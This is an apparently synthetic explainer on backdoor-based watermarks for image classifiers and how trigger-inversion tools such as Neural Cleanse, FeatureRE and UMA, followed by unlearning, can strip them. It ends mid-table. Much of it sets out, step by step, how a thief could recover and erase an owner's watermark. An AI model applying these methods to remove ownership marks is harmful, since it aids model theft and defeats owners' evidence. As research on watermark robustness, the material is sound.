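# Recovering and unlearning backdoor triggers, and what this means for the robustness of model watermarks

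## How a backdoor becomes a watermark, and how ownership is tested

A model watermark is a hidden mark that lets the owner of a machine-learning model recognise a stolen copy. Training a good model takes data, computing power and expertise, but copying a finished one takes almost none of these. From 2017 onwards, researchers therefore adapted the practice, already used by publishers of images and video, of hiding an identifying signal in the work itself. In the most popular kind of model watermark, the model gives answers chosen in advance to inputs that only the owner knows, and the owner later uses those answers as evidence.

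Such a behaviour is a backdoor, like those that saboteurs plant in models to make them fail on command. Security researchers have built tools to find and erase these backdoors, and a thief can use the same tools on an owner's watermark. If the watermark does not survive them, it is weak proof of ownership.

### From backdoor to watermark

An image classifier computes a score for each class in a fixed list from a picture's pixels, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the classifier's parameters, often millions of numbers, which training adjusts until the answers on a set of labelled examples match the labels. Training doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so whoever supplies the examples can teach the model something false.

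A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input carries a particular trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of American street signs that identified ordinary signs correctly but mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever it carried the trigger, a particular sticker. They did this mainly by poisoning the training data with extra images that carried the sticker and a false label. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%, so a customer who tested the model on ordinary images would have noticed nothing wrong.

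A year later, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used a backdoor to mark a model for its owner. Let f be the true labelling of inputs, T a small secret set of inputs, and T_L a function that gives each member of T a wrong label. Under their definition, a model carries the backdoor if it disagrees with f on at most a small fraction ε of inputs outside T, and with T_L on at most a fraction ε of inputs inside T. A saboteur wants the wrong answers on T because they do damage, while an owner wants them because nobody else would expect those particular answers. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, call watermarking a form of backdoor insertion "used for good by the defender".

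The members of T are the watermark keys. Adi and colleagues used 100 abstract images, assigned each a random class (one swirl of colour was labelled "automobile"), and added two of them to every batch of ordinary training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the watermarked model gave the assigned class for all 100 keys. Its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images it classified correctly, was 93.81%, against 93.42% for a model without a watermark. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, clean accuracy was 73.67% with the watermark and 74.01% without. A large network has enough spare capacity to memorise a hundred keys with almost no effect on its clean accuracy.

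The watermark also survived when Adi and colleagues trained the model further on ordinary data, provided the keys had been part of the training from the start. Keys added to an already trained model were easier to remove. But further training on ordinary pictures doesn't target the keys, and a thief who could work out roughly what they look like would have a much better attack.

Some watermarks are not backdoors. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey and stress test of eleven schemes, describes an early alternative by Uchida and colleagues that writes a message into the model's parameters. To read the message, the owner averages the filters of one layer, multiplies the result by a secret matrix and takes one bit from the sign of each resulting number. An extra term in the training objective pushes those signs towards the message. Reading it requires white-box access, meaning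 access to the parameters. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025) makes the same distinction, and says that black-box methods need only the ability to send queries and often rely on backdoors. Needing only queries is a major practical advantage, because a thief who sells access to a stolen model over the internet exposes only its answers.

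Watermarks on generated text put a statistical pattern into the words a language model writes, so that a reader with the right test can tell where the text came from. *SEAL* (2025) points out that they don't protect the model itself.

### What the keys look like

*Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) proposed three more kinds of key in the same year as Adi and colleagues, and others soon followed. The table lists the ten schemes that *Neural Dehydration* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) attacks with Dehydra, which recovers whole inputs class by class and then trains the model to forget them. A key's target class is the label that the watermarked model learns to give it. A watermark is fixed-class if all its keys share one target class and non-fixed-class if each key has its own.

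| Scheme | Keys | Fixed-class? |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Images from one class with a visible pattern, such as a piece of text, laid over them | Yes |
| Noise | Images from one class with a secret mask of random noise added | Yes |
| Unrelated | Images from a different dataset altogether | Yes |
| Piracy | Images in which certain pixels take extreme values; the owner's signature fixes their positions and the target class | Yes |
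| EWE | Images from one class with a small square added, trained so that the model represents them much like ordinary images of the target class | Yes |
| Adi | Abstract images, each with a random label | No |
| AFS | Images altered so as to lie close to the model's decision boundary, each with its true label | No |
| EW | Ordinary images, each with a random wrong label | No |
| Blind | Ordinary images with a logo blended in almost invisibly, each with a random label | No |
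| Mark | Images with pixels set by the owner's signature, which also determines how each label changes | No |

Several of these designs address specific attacks. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) considers a thief who adds a second watermark and claims to own the model. To counter this, it ties the owner's watermark to how the model learns its ordinary task. *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting* (2019), which introduced EW, assumes that a service provider tries to disrupt the ownership test as it runs. *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Blind, makes the same assumption. A thief who can detect the keys can leave the watermark in place and return a random label whenever a key arrives. Li, Hu and colleagues trained a simple detector to tell keys from ordinary images. It detected the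 keys of four earlier methods with an area under the ROC curve above 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but scored about 0.5 against Blind.

Blind is listed in the table as a non-fixed-class scheme because Li and colleagues chose a target label at random for each image. Lu and colleagues group it the same way, although they write in an appendix that all its keys share one label.

Keys can also be divided into pattern-based keys, which share a visible pattern, and pattern-free keys, which do not. In *Reliable Model Watermarking*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues write a pattern-based key as x(1 − m) + δm, where x is an ordinary image, δ is the pattern, and m is a mask that sets where the pattern goes and how strongly it covers the image. This division does not match the one in the table, since Unrelated has no pattern but a single target class, while Mark has a pattern and many target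 classes. Both divisions matter to an attacker because Neural Cleanse, the classic tool for finding backdoors, looks for one small pattern that sends many images to one class. Content fits that description well, but Adi does not fit it at all.

### The ownership test

Suppose the owner finds an online service that behaves suspiciously like the stolen model. The owner sends it the keys and records the answers. *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example with 90 keys. The watermark accuracy is the share of keys that receive their pre-set answer. If it is high enough, the owner claims ownership of the model.

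A judge needs evidence that the owner did not make up the keys afterwards, because every classifier gets some inputs wrong, and an accuser could collect a hundred of its mistakes and present them as a watermark. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment in advance, which fixes the keys and their labels without revealing them. At the test, the judge opens the commitment, confirms that the labels are wrong, and then compares them with the model's answers. Anyone who sees the opened keys can retrain the model on them with different labels, so the basic version of the test needs a judge who keeps them secret. Adi and colleagues also sketch a version that proves the match without revealing the keys.

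A perfect score on the keys is good evidence of ownership because, as *On Function-Coupled Watermarks* argues, a model without the watermark cannot recognise the keys and is exceedingly unlikely to score perfectly by accident. But owners cannot insist on a perfect score, because copying and tampering weaken a watermark. Jia and colleagues tested EWE against model extraction, in which a thief trains a copy of a model from its answers to many queries. The copies gave the pre-set answer on just over 38% of the keys on average, which was still enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence in fewer than 100 queries.

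Models without the watermark still match some of the keys. Adi and colleagues' unmarked CIFAR-10 model matched 7.0% of the keys and their unmarked CIFAR-100 model matched 1.0%, about what guessing among ten or a hundred classes would give. In Li and colleagues' tests, unmarked models matched 9% to 13% of the keys. So the owner needs a decision threshold, the watermark accuracy above which a suspect model counts as a copy.

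Lukas and colleagues found that none of the papers they surveyed gave a method for setting the threshold, so they worked out their own. For each scheme, they generated 100 random sets of 100 keys and tested them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models. They fitted a normal distribution to the number of matches and chose a threshold that an unmarked model would exceed only 5% of the time. For the Adi scheme, this threshold was 15.0%. A calculation based on random guessing gives nearly the same figure. A model that guesses among ten classes gets 10 keys in 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and stays below 10 + 1.645 × 3 ≈ 14.9 in 95% of cases.

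Other schemes differ greatly from this. The CIFAR-10 threshold for Noise was 48.7%, probably because an unmarked model puts most of the noisy images into one class and so scores very high whenever that class happens to be the target. This happens less often on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and the threshold there was 2.3%. For AFS, the CIFAR-10 threshold was 53.3%. AFS keys carry their true labels, so a good classifier gets many of them right, and a developer who trains a model to resist altered images will raise the score further without having stolen anything. Lu and colleagues, using a different network and their own implementation, put the AFS threshold at 21.0%. An owner therefore can't rely on a threshold measured for a different scheme, dataset or kind of model.

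Accuracy on the keys can vary even within a single model's training. *Neural Network Laundering* (2020) tracked an unmarked classifier of handwritten digits through training and found that its accuracy on "unrelated" keys never settled, so a developer could happen to stop training when it was high. The paper argues that a score below the highest one that occurs naturally is not evidence of ownership, and that a score slightly above it may be only weak evidence.

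An ownership test also needs a limit on how often it accuses an innocent party. A 5% false-positive rate is adequate for comparing attacks in a laboratory, but it would label one honest model in twenty as stolen. *ChainMarks* (2025) requires the chance of succeeding by guessing to be less than one in ten million, and finds that 14 matches in 100 are enough to meet that limit. This threshold depends on the match rates measured for ChainMarks's own keys. With random labels over ten classes, guessing produces at least 14 matches about one time in eight, and the one-in-ten-million limit would require 29.

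### Reading a rescaled score

Since thresholds differ so much, a watermark accuracy of 30% may be damning under one scheme and meaningless under another. Lukas and colleagues rescale the scores so that the threshold always sits at the same point, and Lu and colleagues adopt their formula:

S(x; θ) = max(0, [(1 − θ′)x + θ′ − θ] / (1 − θ)), with θ′ = 0.5

Here x is the measured watermark accuracy, θ is the scheme's own threshold, and θ′ is the common threshold. A model at its scheme's threshold gets 50%, a model that answers every key correctly gets 100%, and values in between are scaled linearly.

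The lower end of this scale is easy to misread. When θ = 0.05, the formula becomes (0.5x + 0.45)/0.95. If no key gets its pre-set answer after an attack, x is 0, but the rescaled score is still about 47%. An entry of 47% in a table of results can therefore mean that the watermark is completely gone, although it looks as if half of it survived. Scores above the threshold can also overstate how much of the watermark survives. For example, a rescaled score of 60% means that only 24% of the keys get their pre-set answers.

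The lowest possible score is (0.5 − θ)/(1 − θ), or zero where θ is above 0.5, so it varies by scheme. With the CIFAR-10 thresholds of Lu and colleagues, it is 47.6% for EWE (θ = 4.5%), 5.7% for Noise (θ = 47.0%), and between 36.7% and 44.9% for the other eight schemes. An attack that reduces EWE to 47.6% and Noise to 5.7% has therefore done equally well against both.

### What the thief has, and what counts as removal

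A thief usually has more access to a stolen model than the owner who is testing it. *iSeal* (2025) describes thieves of language models as controlling both the parameters and the process that produces the answers, while the verifier can only send queries. Lu and colleagues list several ways to get the parameters, such as downloading a model under a research licence and then ignoring its terms, or decrypting one from the memory of a device that runs it. Parameters can also leak, and Zhu and colleagues cite Facebook's LLaMA as an example.

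The attacker in *Neural Dehydration* has white-box access and knows that the model contains a watermark, but knows neither which scheme the owner used nor any of the keys. What remains is the question of data. A thief with a full labelled training set could train a model honestly and would have no need to steal one, yet earlier tests were often generous on this point. Adi and colleagues let their attacker fine-tune with as much data as had gone into the original training, and Lukas and colleagues allowed up to a third of the dataset for attacks that modify a model. Lu and colleagues consider three poorer thieves:

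- One has a few correctly labelled samples of the right kind, 1,000 images in the case of CIFAR-10, or 2% of the training set.
- One has unlabelled samples from elsewhere, such as 2,000 images from CIFAR-100 for a model trained on CIFAR-10. The stolen model itself can supply labels for them.
- One has no data at all and must make do with what the parameters reveal.

Setting every parameter to zero removes any watermark but also destroys the model, so an attack succeeds only if verification fails while the model stays useful. Lukas and colleagues require watermark accuracy below the threshold and a loss of at most five percentage points of test accuracy. Lu and colleagues keep the first condition but accept any model that retains 90% of its original accuracy, arguing that their attacker has much less data to repair the damage with. For a classifier that starts at 94%, the minimum is 89% under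 the first rule and 84.6% under the second, so the same attack can fail under the first and succeed under the second.

Under either rule, a thief can escape detection without removing every trace of the watermark. With Adi's keys and a threshold of 14.25%, a model that still gives the pre-set answer to 14 keys in 100 would not be identified as stolen, because the owner can no longer tell it from a model that somebody else trained honestly.

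## Searching each class for a hidden trigger

A thief who has none of the owner's keys can still search the stolen model for inputs that behave like them. The standard method is trigger inversion, which uses an optimiser to look for a small input change that pushes many inputs into a chosen class. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known version, meant for inspecting models that a customer has bought or downloaded. The inspector has the model's parameters and some clean, correctly labelled images but has never seen the trigger. A thief with white-box access and a little data is in almost the same position.

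### A shortcut into the target class

An image can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, each measuring some feature. A classifier divides this space into regions, one per class. A tiny change tailored to one picture of a cat may be enough to make the classifier label it "dog", but a single change that does this to every picture is normally large, because it has to overcome whatever features each picture has.

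Adding the trigger to any image makes a backdoored model assign it to the target class, so every image is only a small change away from that class. Let d(i) be the size of the smallest single change that moves images from all other classes into class i, and let |T| be the size of a trigger for class t. The trigger is one such change, so d(t) ≤ |T|. Wang, Yao and colleagues also expect |T| to be much smaller than d(i) for every other class, because an attacker wants the trigger to go unnoticed. An inspector can therefore estimate d for each class and look for one that is abnormally low.

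The inequality holds for any trigger that works on all inputs, but expecting |T| to be small means assuming that the saboteur wants the trigger to go unnoticed. A watermark's owner has less reason to keep the keys small, since nobody else sees them before the ownership test.

### The search and the comparison

To test class t, Neural Cleanse takes a set of clean images x and alters them all in the same way, x′ = x(1 − m) + δm. This is the same formula as for pattern-based watermark keys, with pattern δ and mask m. The optimiser then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

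Σ ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

The first term adds up the classification loss ℓ over the images. This loss is high when the model f gives class t a low probability. In the second term, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels that the pattern replaces, and λ sets how heavily the mask's size counts. At each step, the optimiser calculates how a slight change to each value of m and δ would affect the total, then adjusts them all to lower it. Mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 because this calculation needs values that vary smoothly. Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during optimisation so that the model assigns more than 99% of the altered images to class t.

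Repeating the search for every class gives a list of mask sizes. To find outliers, Neural Cleanse takes the median size, then each size's distance from it, and then the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. The anomaly index of a class with mask size s is

|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

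Here is an example with invented mask sizes, in pixels, for a ten-class model:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size (invented) | 52 | 61 | 47 | 70 | 58 | 12 | 64 | 55 | 66 | 60 |
| Distance from median | 7 | 2 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 47 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Anomaly index | 0.79 | 0.22 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.11 | 5.28 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.11 |

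The median size is 59 and the MAD is 6, so the denominator is about 8.9. Class 5 has an index of 5.28 and is the only one above 2. The test would flag any mask smaller than about 41 pixels. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, class 5 would score less than 3, because its small mask lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation.

### What the first tests recovered

Wang, Yao and colleagues tried this on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They made four of the six themselves by stamping a white square over about 1% of the image in part of the training data. The other two were face-recognition models from the inventors of the Trojan Attack, which builds a trigger around particular neurons. One had a square trigger, and the other had a logo of text and a symbol, much like the keys of the Content watermark.

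All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean models were below 2. Neural Cleanse flagged the true target class in every backdoored model, but it also flagged 23 non-target classes in one model and one in another. Six backdoored models is a small sample, and there were only five different clean models for estimating false alarms, because the two Trojan Attack models share one clean original.

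The recovered masks were all smaller than the original triggers, in one case by a factor of more than ten:

| Model | Classes | Original trigger size | Recovered mask size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
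| Trojan Attack, logo | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The search recovers a substitute and rarely the trigger itself. Each substitute activated the backdoor on more than 97.5% of images, slightly more than the original trigger did. In the first four models, the substitute appeared in the same place as the original square, with some pixels missing or in other colours. In the Trojan Attack models, it appeared somewhere else and looked quite different. Wang, Yao and colleagues say the substitutes differ because a model may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, and because the penalty on size removes every pixel the backdoor doesn't need.

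### Noticing, naming and activating

An inspector may find only that a model has a trigger, or may also identify the class it leads to or recover an input that activates it. Published success rates differ in which of these results they measure. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe a US intelligence research programme in which teams competed to tell backdoored models from clean ones. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach. In five rounds on image classifiers, the best inversion method reached an area under the ROC curve of between 0.86 and 0.93. Those figures measure only whether a team detected a backdoor. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, count a detection as successful only if it also names the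 right class.

Detecting a watermark is of little use to a thief who already knows the model contains one. Identifying the target class narrows the search for the trigger, and finding an input that activates the watermark lets the thief train the model to forget it. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) points out that researchers long cared more about identifying the class than about reconstructing triggers precisely, partly because even a rough reconstruction could be good enough to repair the model.

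But an input that produces the target class doesn't necessarily do so through the backdoor. To check, Wang, Yao and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most strongly to the trigger. In the traffic-sign model, their average activation was 43 on clean images, 270 with the substitute and 304 with the original trigger, so both patterns worked through much the same mechanism. In the Trojan Attack model with the square, the figures were 2.1, 8.1 and 17.1. The substitute produced less than half the activation of the original, although it fooled the model just as reliably. A thief can't run this check, because it requires the original trigger.

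### Large triggers and triggers that change with the input

A bigger trigger allows a bigger mask, and at some point the target class no longer stands out. If class 5 in the invented example needed a mask of 45 pixels, its index would be only 1.57 and the test would not flag it. The test failed on the traffic-sign model once the white square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for the YouTube faces. When a model has more classes, pushing every image into an innocent class takes a larger change, so a larger trigger can still stand out. Even when the test fails, a thief can ignore the threshold and start with the class that has the smallest mask, which in the example is still class 5.

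A trigger can also be a slight warping of the whole image, a photographic filter, or a different pattern for every input. No single mask and pattern can reproduce these, and *BEAGLE* (2023) argues that inversion is ineffective when the inspector doesn't know what form the trigger takes. Yang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models whose makers had poisoned as little of the training data as the attack allowed. It identified the right class in 90% of trials with a small patch, but in only 44% with input-dependent triggers and 26% with warping.

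FeatureRE, which Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, moves the search from pixels to the model's internal features. Write the model as two parts, g, which turns an image into features, and h, which turns features into class scores. The starting observation is that triggered images, however different they look, have nearly the same values on a small set of features, while their other features vary freely. Geometrically, they lie close to a flat surface, or hyperplane. FeatureRE looks for those features and values by minimising

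ℓ(t, h((1 − m)·g(x) + m·p))

Here m is a mask over features and p holds the values to insert. An arbitrary p might not correspond to any real image, so FeatureRE also trains a small network F that alters images, and sets p to the average features of the altered images. To keep the result plausible, each altered image F(x) must stay close to the original x, the altered images must have similar values for the masked features, and the mask may cover only a small part of the feature space, 5% by default. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the resulting trigger succeeds more than 80% of the time.

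Wang, Mei and colleagues tested it on 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 models for each attack, using ten clean images per class. It classified 98% of the models correctly for patches, 93% for both filters and warping, and 95% for input-dependent triggers. K-Arm, a faster relative of Neural Cleanse, scored 100% on patches but missed every filter backdoor, so its 50% accuracy on filters came entirely from classifying the clean models correctly.

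FeatureRE's weak point is its assumption that the trigger's features are separate from the others. When Wang, Mei and colleagues trained backdoored models to mix the two, FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%. The mixing also cut the models' clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4%. A saboteur might accept that, but it is a large loss for an owner who wants to sell the model.

### Triggers for some source classes, and many target classes

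Neural Cleanse searches for one pattern that works on images from every class. A source-specific backdoor responds only when the pattern appears on images from certain classes, so a search that uses images from every class may never find it. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study in which such a backdoor defeated every existing detector except one that needs examples of triggered images.

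Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed searching every pair of source and target class separately. They tested this on only one pair, in a model of handwritten digits, and it worked. A trigger planted on one class often also works on images from other classes, which helps the ordinary search. Yang and colleagues removed this effect by adding training images from the other classes that carried the trigger but kept their correct labels. Neural Cleanse's success rate then dropped from 94% to 48% for a small patch and from 78% to 10% for a single-pixel trigger. Watermark owners could do the same with Content, Noise and EWE, whose keys all start from images of one class.

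Comparing masks across classes is less reliable when many classes are targets, because an outlier test needs most classes to be normal. If five of the ten invented classes had masks of 11 to 15 pixels and the rest had masks of 55 to 66, the median would fall to about 35, and even the smallest mask would have an index of only 0.7. In the traffic-sign model, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own triggers.

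Wang, Yao and colleagues still recovered a correct trigger for every affected class, although the test meant to identify those classes had failed. A thief can skip that test by treating every class as suspect, so spreading keys over many classes is not enough to protect a watermark. FeatureRE, which judges each class pair separately, correctly classified 90% of 20 models in a test where the trigger moved inputs from each class to the next. Adi's and other non-fixed-class watermarks resist the search because their keys share no pattern for it to find.

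Several triggers for one class are less of a problem. When nine white squares in different positions all made the model predict the same traffic sign, a single search found only one of them, but after three rounds of finding and erasing triggers, none worked more than 5% of the time.

### Natural patterns that look like triggers

Models that nobody has tampered with also contain shortcuts. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, which are fixed input changes that work like a trigger but that nobody planted. A patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, 0.9% of the image, made one ImageNet classifier assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. The planted trigger shown for comparison covered 4.6% of the image, so size alone can't separate natural patterns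 from planted ones.

Reese and colleagues found a clearer difference between natural and planted triggers when they optimised patches for traffic-sign models from one round of the competition. The natural triggers were less reliable than the planted ones, which worked almost every time. Those models had some training against hostile inputs, which may partly explain the difference. On backdoored models, the search often found the planted trigger. Among small patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time and started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% led to that trigger's target class.

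Natural shortcuts cause false alarms, and Neural Cleanse raises many more of them than its first tests suggested. Yang and colleagues ran it five times on each of ten clean models per dataset. It reported a backdoor in 28% of runs on CIFAR-10, 38% on traffic signs and 90% on a 40-class set of small photographs. The threshold would produce some of these false alarms by chance. If ten mask sizes were independent draws from a normal distribution, at least one would fall two standard deviations below the average about a fifth of the time. The remaining false alarms suggest that some classes have features so distinctive that a small pattern can imitate them.

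Classes that have small masks but no backdoor can also hide a real backdoor, because the target class no longer has the only small mask. This is more serious for a thief than a false alarm, which wastes some effort, because missing the target class leaves the watermark in place.

Unlearning-based Model Ablation, or UMA, which Zhao, Li and Chen (2024) describe in *UMA*, deals with natural features by removing them before the search. For each class k, it trains a copy M′ of the model M to stop recognising ordinary images of that class, while disturbing everything else as little as possible. The objective is to minimise

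Σₖ |M′(x)ₖ − lₖ| + Σₒ ℓ(y, M′(x)) + β Σₒ ‖M′(x) − M(x)‖

The first sum runs over images of class k and the other two over images of all other classes. M′(x)ₖ is the score for class k, and lₖ is the average score that the original model gives class k on images that don't belong to it. If k is "dog", the first term pushes the dog score of a dog picture toward the average that the original model gives pictures of other things. The second term preserves correct answers y on the other classes, and the third, with weight β, keeps the scores on those images near their old values. UMA also freezes the first 40% to 50% of the layers. The hope is that if class k has a backdoor, it survives these changes and becomes the easiest remaining way to make the model predict k.

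UMA then runs a search much like Neural Cleanse's on the altered model. Finally, it tests each recovered pattern on a roughly trained clean model and discards any that succeeds at least 30% of the time, because natural patterns, unlike planted triggers, tend to work on other models too.

Zhao and colleagues tested UMA on 1,700 models. On 1,000 of them, from a competition whose organisers deliberately made the backdoors hard to detect, UMA's area under the ROC curve averaged 0.91, compared with 0.72 for Neural Cleanse. They also measured what each step contributes on CIFAR-10 models with five kinds of trigger. Without the check on a second model, false alarms rose from 6.4% to 24%, but the share of missed backdoors fell from 14.8% to 7.6%, so the check rejects some real triggers. Taking away the removal step as well reduced the average area from 0.90 to 0.66. For triggers made by combining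 two ordinary objects, the area fell from 0.89 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

Yang and colleagues address the same problem without retraining the model. They add a penalty to the search whenever the altered images resemble the class's typical features, so that the search favours other changes that move images into the class. The penalty raised Neural Cleanse's success rate against warping on CIFAR-10 from 26% to 54%, but the method still raised a false alarm in 72% of runs on the 40-class photographs. The penalty worked better with MMBD, a detector that measures how far one class's score can rise above all the others. This combination had false-alarm rates of 4% to 14% across the three datasets.

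These methods all work only if the optimiser can approach the trigger gradually. Reese and colleagues note that training can make a backdoor respond only to its exact pattern, in which case a search that gets close to the pattern still finds nothing.

### The cost of searching every class

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each class, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of classes. On the YouTube Face model, one search took 14.6 seconds on a single graphics processor, and all 1,283 took 5.2 hours. For the larger Trojan Attack models, with 2,622 classes, a full scan could take up to 17 days. Searching every pair of source and target class would take about nine months for the YouTube Face model, at 14.6 seconds a pair. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer search could avoid most of this computation, but they did not test one.

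They tested a shortcut for the ordinary scan. The first few steps of each search give a rough mask size, so they stopped early, kept the 100 classes with the smallest masks, and ran full searches only on those and on 100 random classes for comparison. This cut the time to 1.3 hours and still found the target class, with almost the same anomaly index.

Stopping early can also discard the right class. In one competition model that Reese and colleagues describe, the target class's mask stayed larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation. K-Arm chooses which class to work on next partly at random and partly by how small each mask is and how quickly it is shrinking, so a class whose mask shrinks slowly at first can be chosen again. K-Arm took 62% to 99% less time than methods that search every class in full.

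A faster search for each class also shortens the scan. UMA scanned a CIFAR-10 model in 195 seconds, against 800 for Neural Cleanse, even though UMA alters the model separately for each class. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies the class-by-class search to customised versions of CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. The search tries to raise the target class's score and lower only that of its strongest competitor, which is meant to give fast progress however many classes there are. It runs for 32 optimisation steps per class. It uses unlabelled images unrelated to the model's task, so a thief could collect them even without data like the owner's.

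## Unlearning a recovered trigger

Once a thief has a trigger that activates the watermark, the next step is unlearning, which means training the model further so that the trigger no longer produces its original answer. The thief has to choose which answer the model should learn instead, and to avoid harming the model's performance on other inputs.

### Relabelling stamped images

The simplest method resembles the poisoning that created the backdoor, except that the labels are correct. The thief stamps the recovered trigger on clean images and briefly trains the model on them. A stamped picture of a cat keeps the label "cat", so the model learns to ignore the stamp.

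The inventors of Neural Cleanse tried this on their six backdoored models. For most of the models they took a tenth of the original training data, stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of those images, and trained for one epoch, a single pass through the data. They then repeated the procedure with the original trigger, and again with no trigger at all. The table shows how often the original trigger still worked afterwards:

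| Model | Before | Recovered trigger | Original trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.1% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
| Trojan Attack, square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Trojan Attack, logo | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

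Unlearning with the recovered trigger lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points and raised it in four of the six models. In the four models other than the two Trojan Attack models, training on clean images alone barely weakened the backdoor, because clean images don't contain the trigger and so do little to change the model's response to it. In the two Trojan Attack models, clean images alone accounted for most or all of the weakening, so those results are little evidence of how good a recovered trigger has to be.

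Repairing a class that has no backdoor does the model little harm. In the two face models with false alarms, erasing the false triggers lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a thief can repair every class without losing much accuracy.

### When an approximate trigger is enough

In *Neural Network Laundering*, retraining on a recovered pattern removed the watermark even though the pattern did not visibly resemble the text the owner had used. The paper suggests that an owner can't control exactly which features a model learns from the keys, so an inexact copy may share enough of them for the removal to work.

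In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) describe those shared features as a direction in the model's feature space. They found this direction by subtracting the average features of clean images from those of the same images with the trigger. They then moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along it. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance that the trigger itself would have moved them. Many different patterns can move features in this direction, so a substitute trigger can activate the backdoor.

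Whether a substitute trigger can also erase the backdoor depends on what the training changes. The model might stop connecting this direction with the target class, which would disable every trigger that relies on it. Or it might only stop the stamped pattern from pushing features in this direction, and a sufficiently different pattern would still work.

Experiments by Abad and colleagues suggest that relabelling often does only the latter. They fine-tuned backdoored models on images with the original trigger and correct labels, and the trigger's success rate fell almost to chance for most trigger types. New patterns, calculated for each image to push its features in the backdoor direction, often still worked. This would worry a customer who wants a safe model, but it matters much less to a thief, because the ownership test uses only the keys that the owner fixed in advance.

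A second experiment is more relevant to a thief, who has to start from a substitute for the real trigger. Abad and colleagues trained the model on relabelled images carrying their calculated patterns. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed above 95% for three of the four backdoor types. But their patterns differ from image to image, so the model had no single pattern to learn to ignore. Neural Cleanse produces one pattern for all images, which is probably easier to unlearn.

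Deleting neurons requires the recovered trigger to match the original more closely than retraining does. In the Trojan Attack model with the square trigger, Neural Cleanse disabled the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most strongly to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger then worked only 10.1% of the time, but the original still worked 87.3% of the time. A thief, who can test only the recovered trigger, would have concluded that the watermark was nearly gone.

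### Choosing the new answer

True labels are the natural choice for stamped photographs, but if the owner's keys are abstract images or pictures from another dataset, they have no correct class. For these, the thief can assign random labels, train the model to give every class the same probability, or use gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to raise the loss on the old label.

These options differ in how strongly they change the model. A classifier turns its class scores into probabilities, and each training step changes the scores by an amount that depends on those probabilities. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) gives the formula for gradient ascent. If the old label t has probability pₜ, each step lowers its score in proportion to 1 − pₜ and raises the score of every other class k in proportion to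 pₖ.

Suppose a ten-class model gives the old label a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine classes 0.01. The same calculation for each option gives these pushes on the old label's score:

| New answer | Push at the start | Push once all classes are equally likely | Where training settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | −0.91 | −0.10 | The true class has nearly all the probability |
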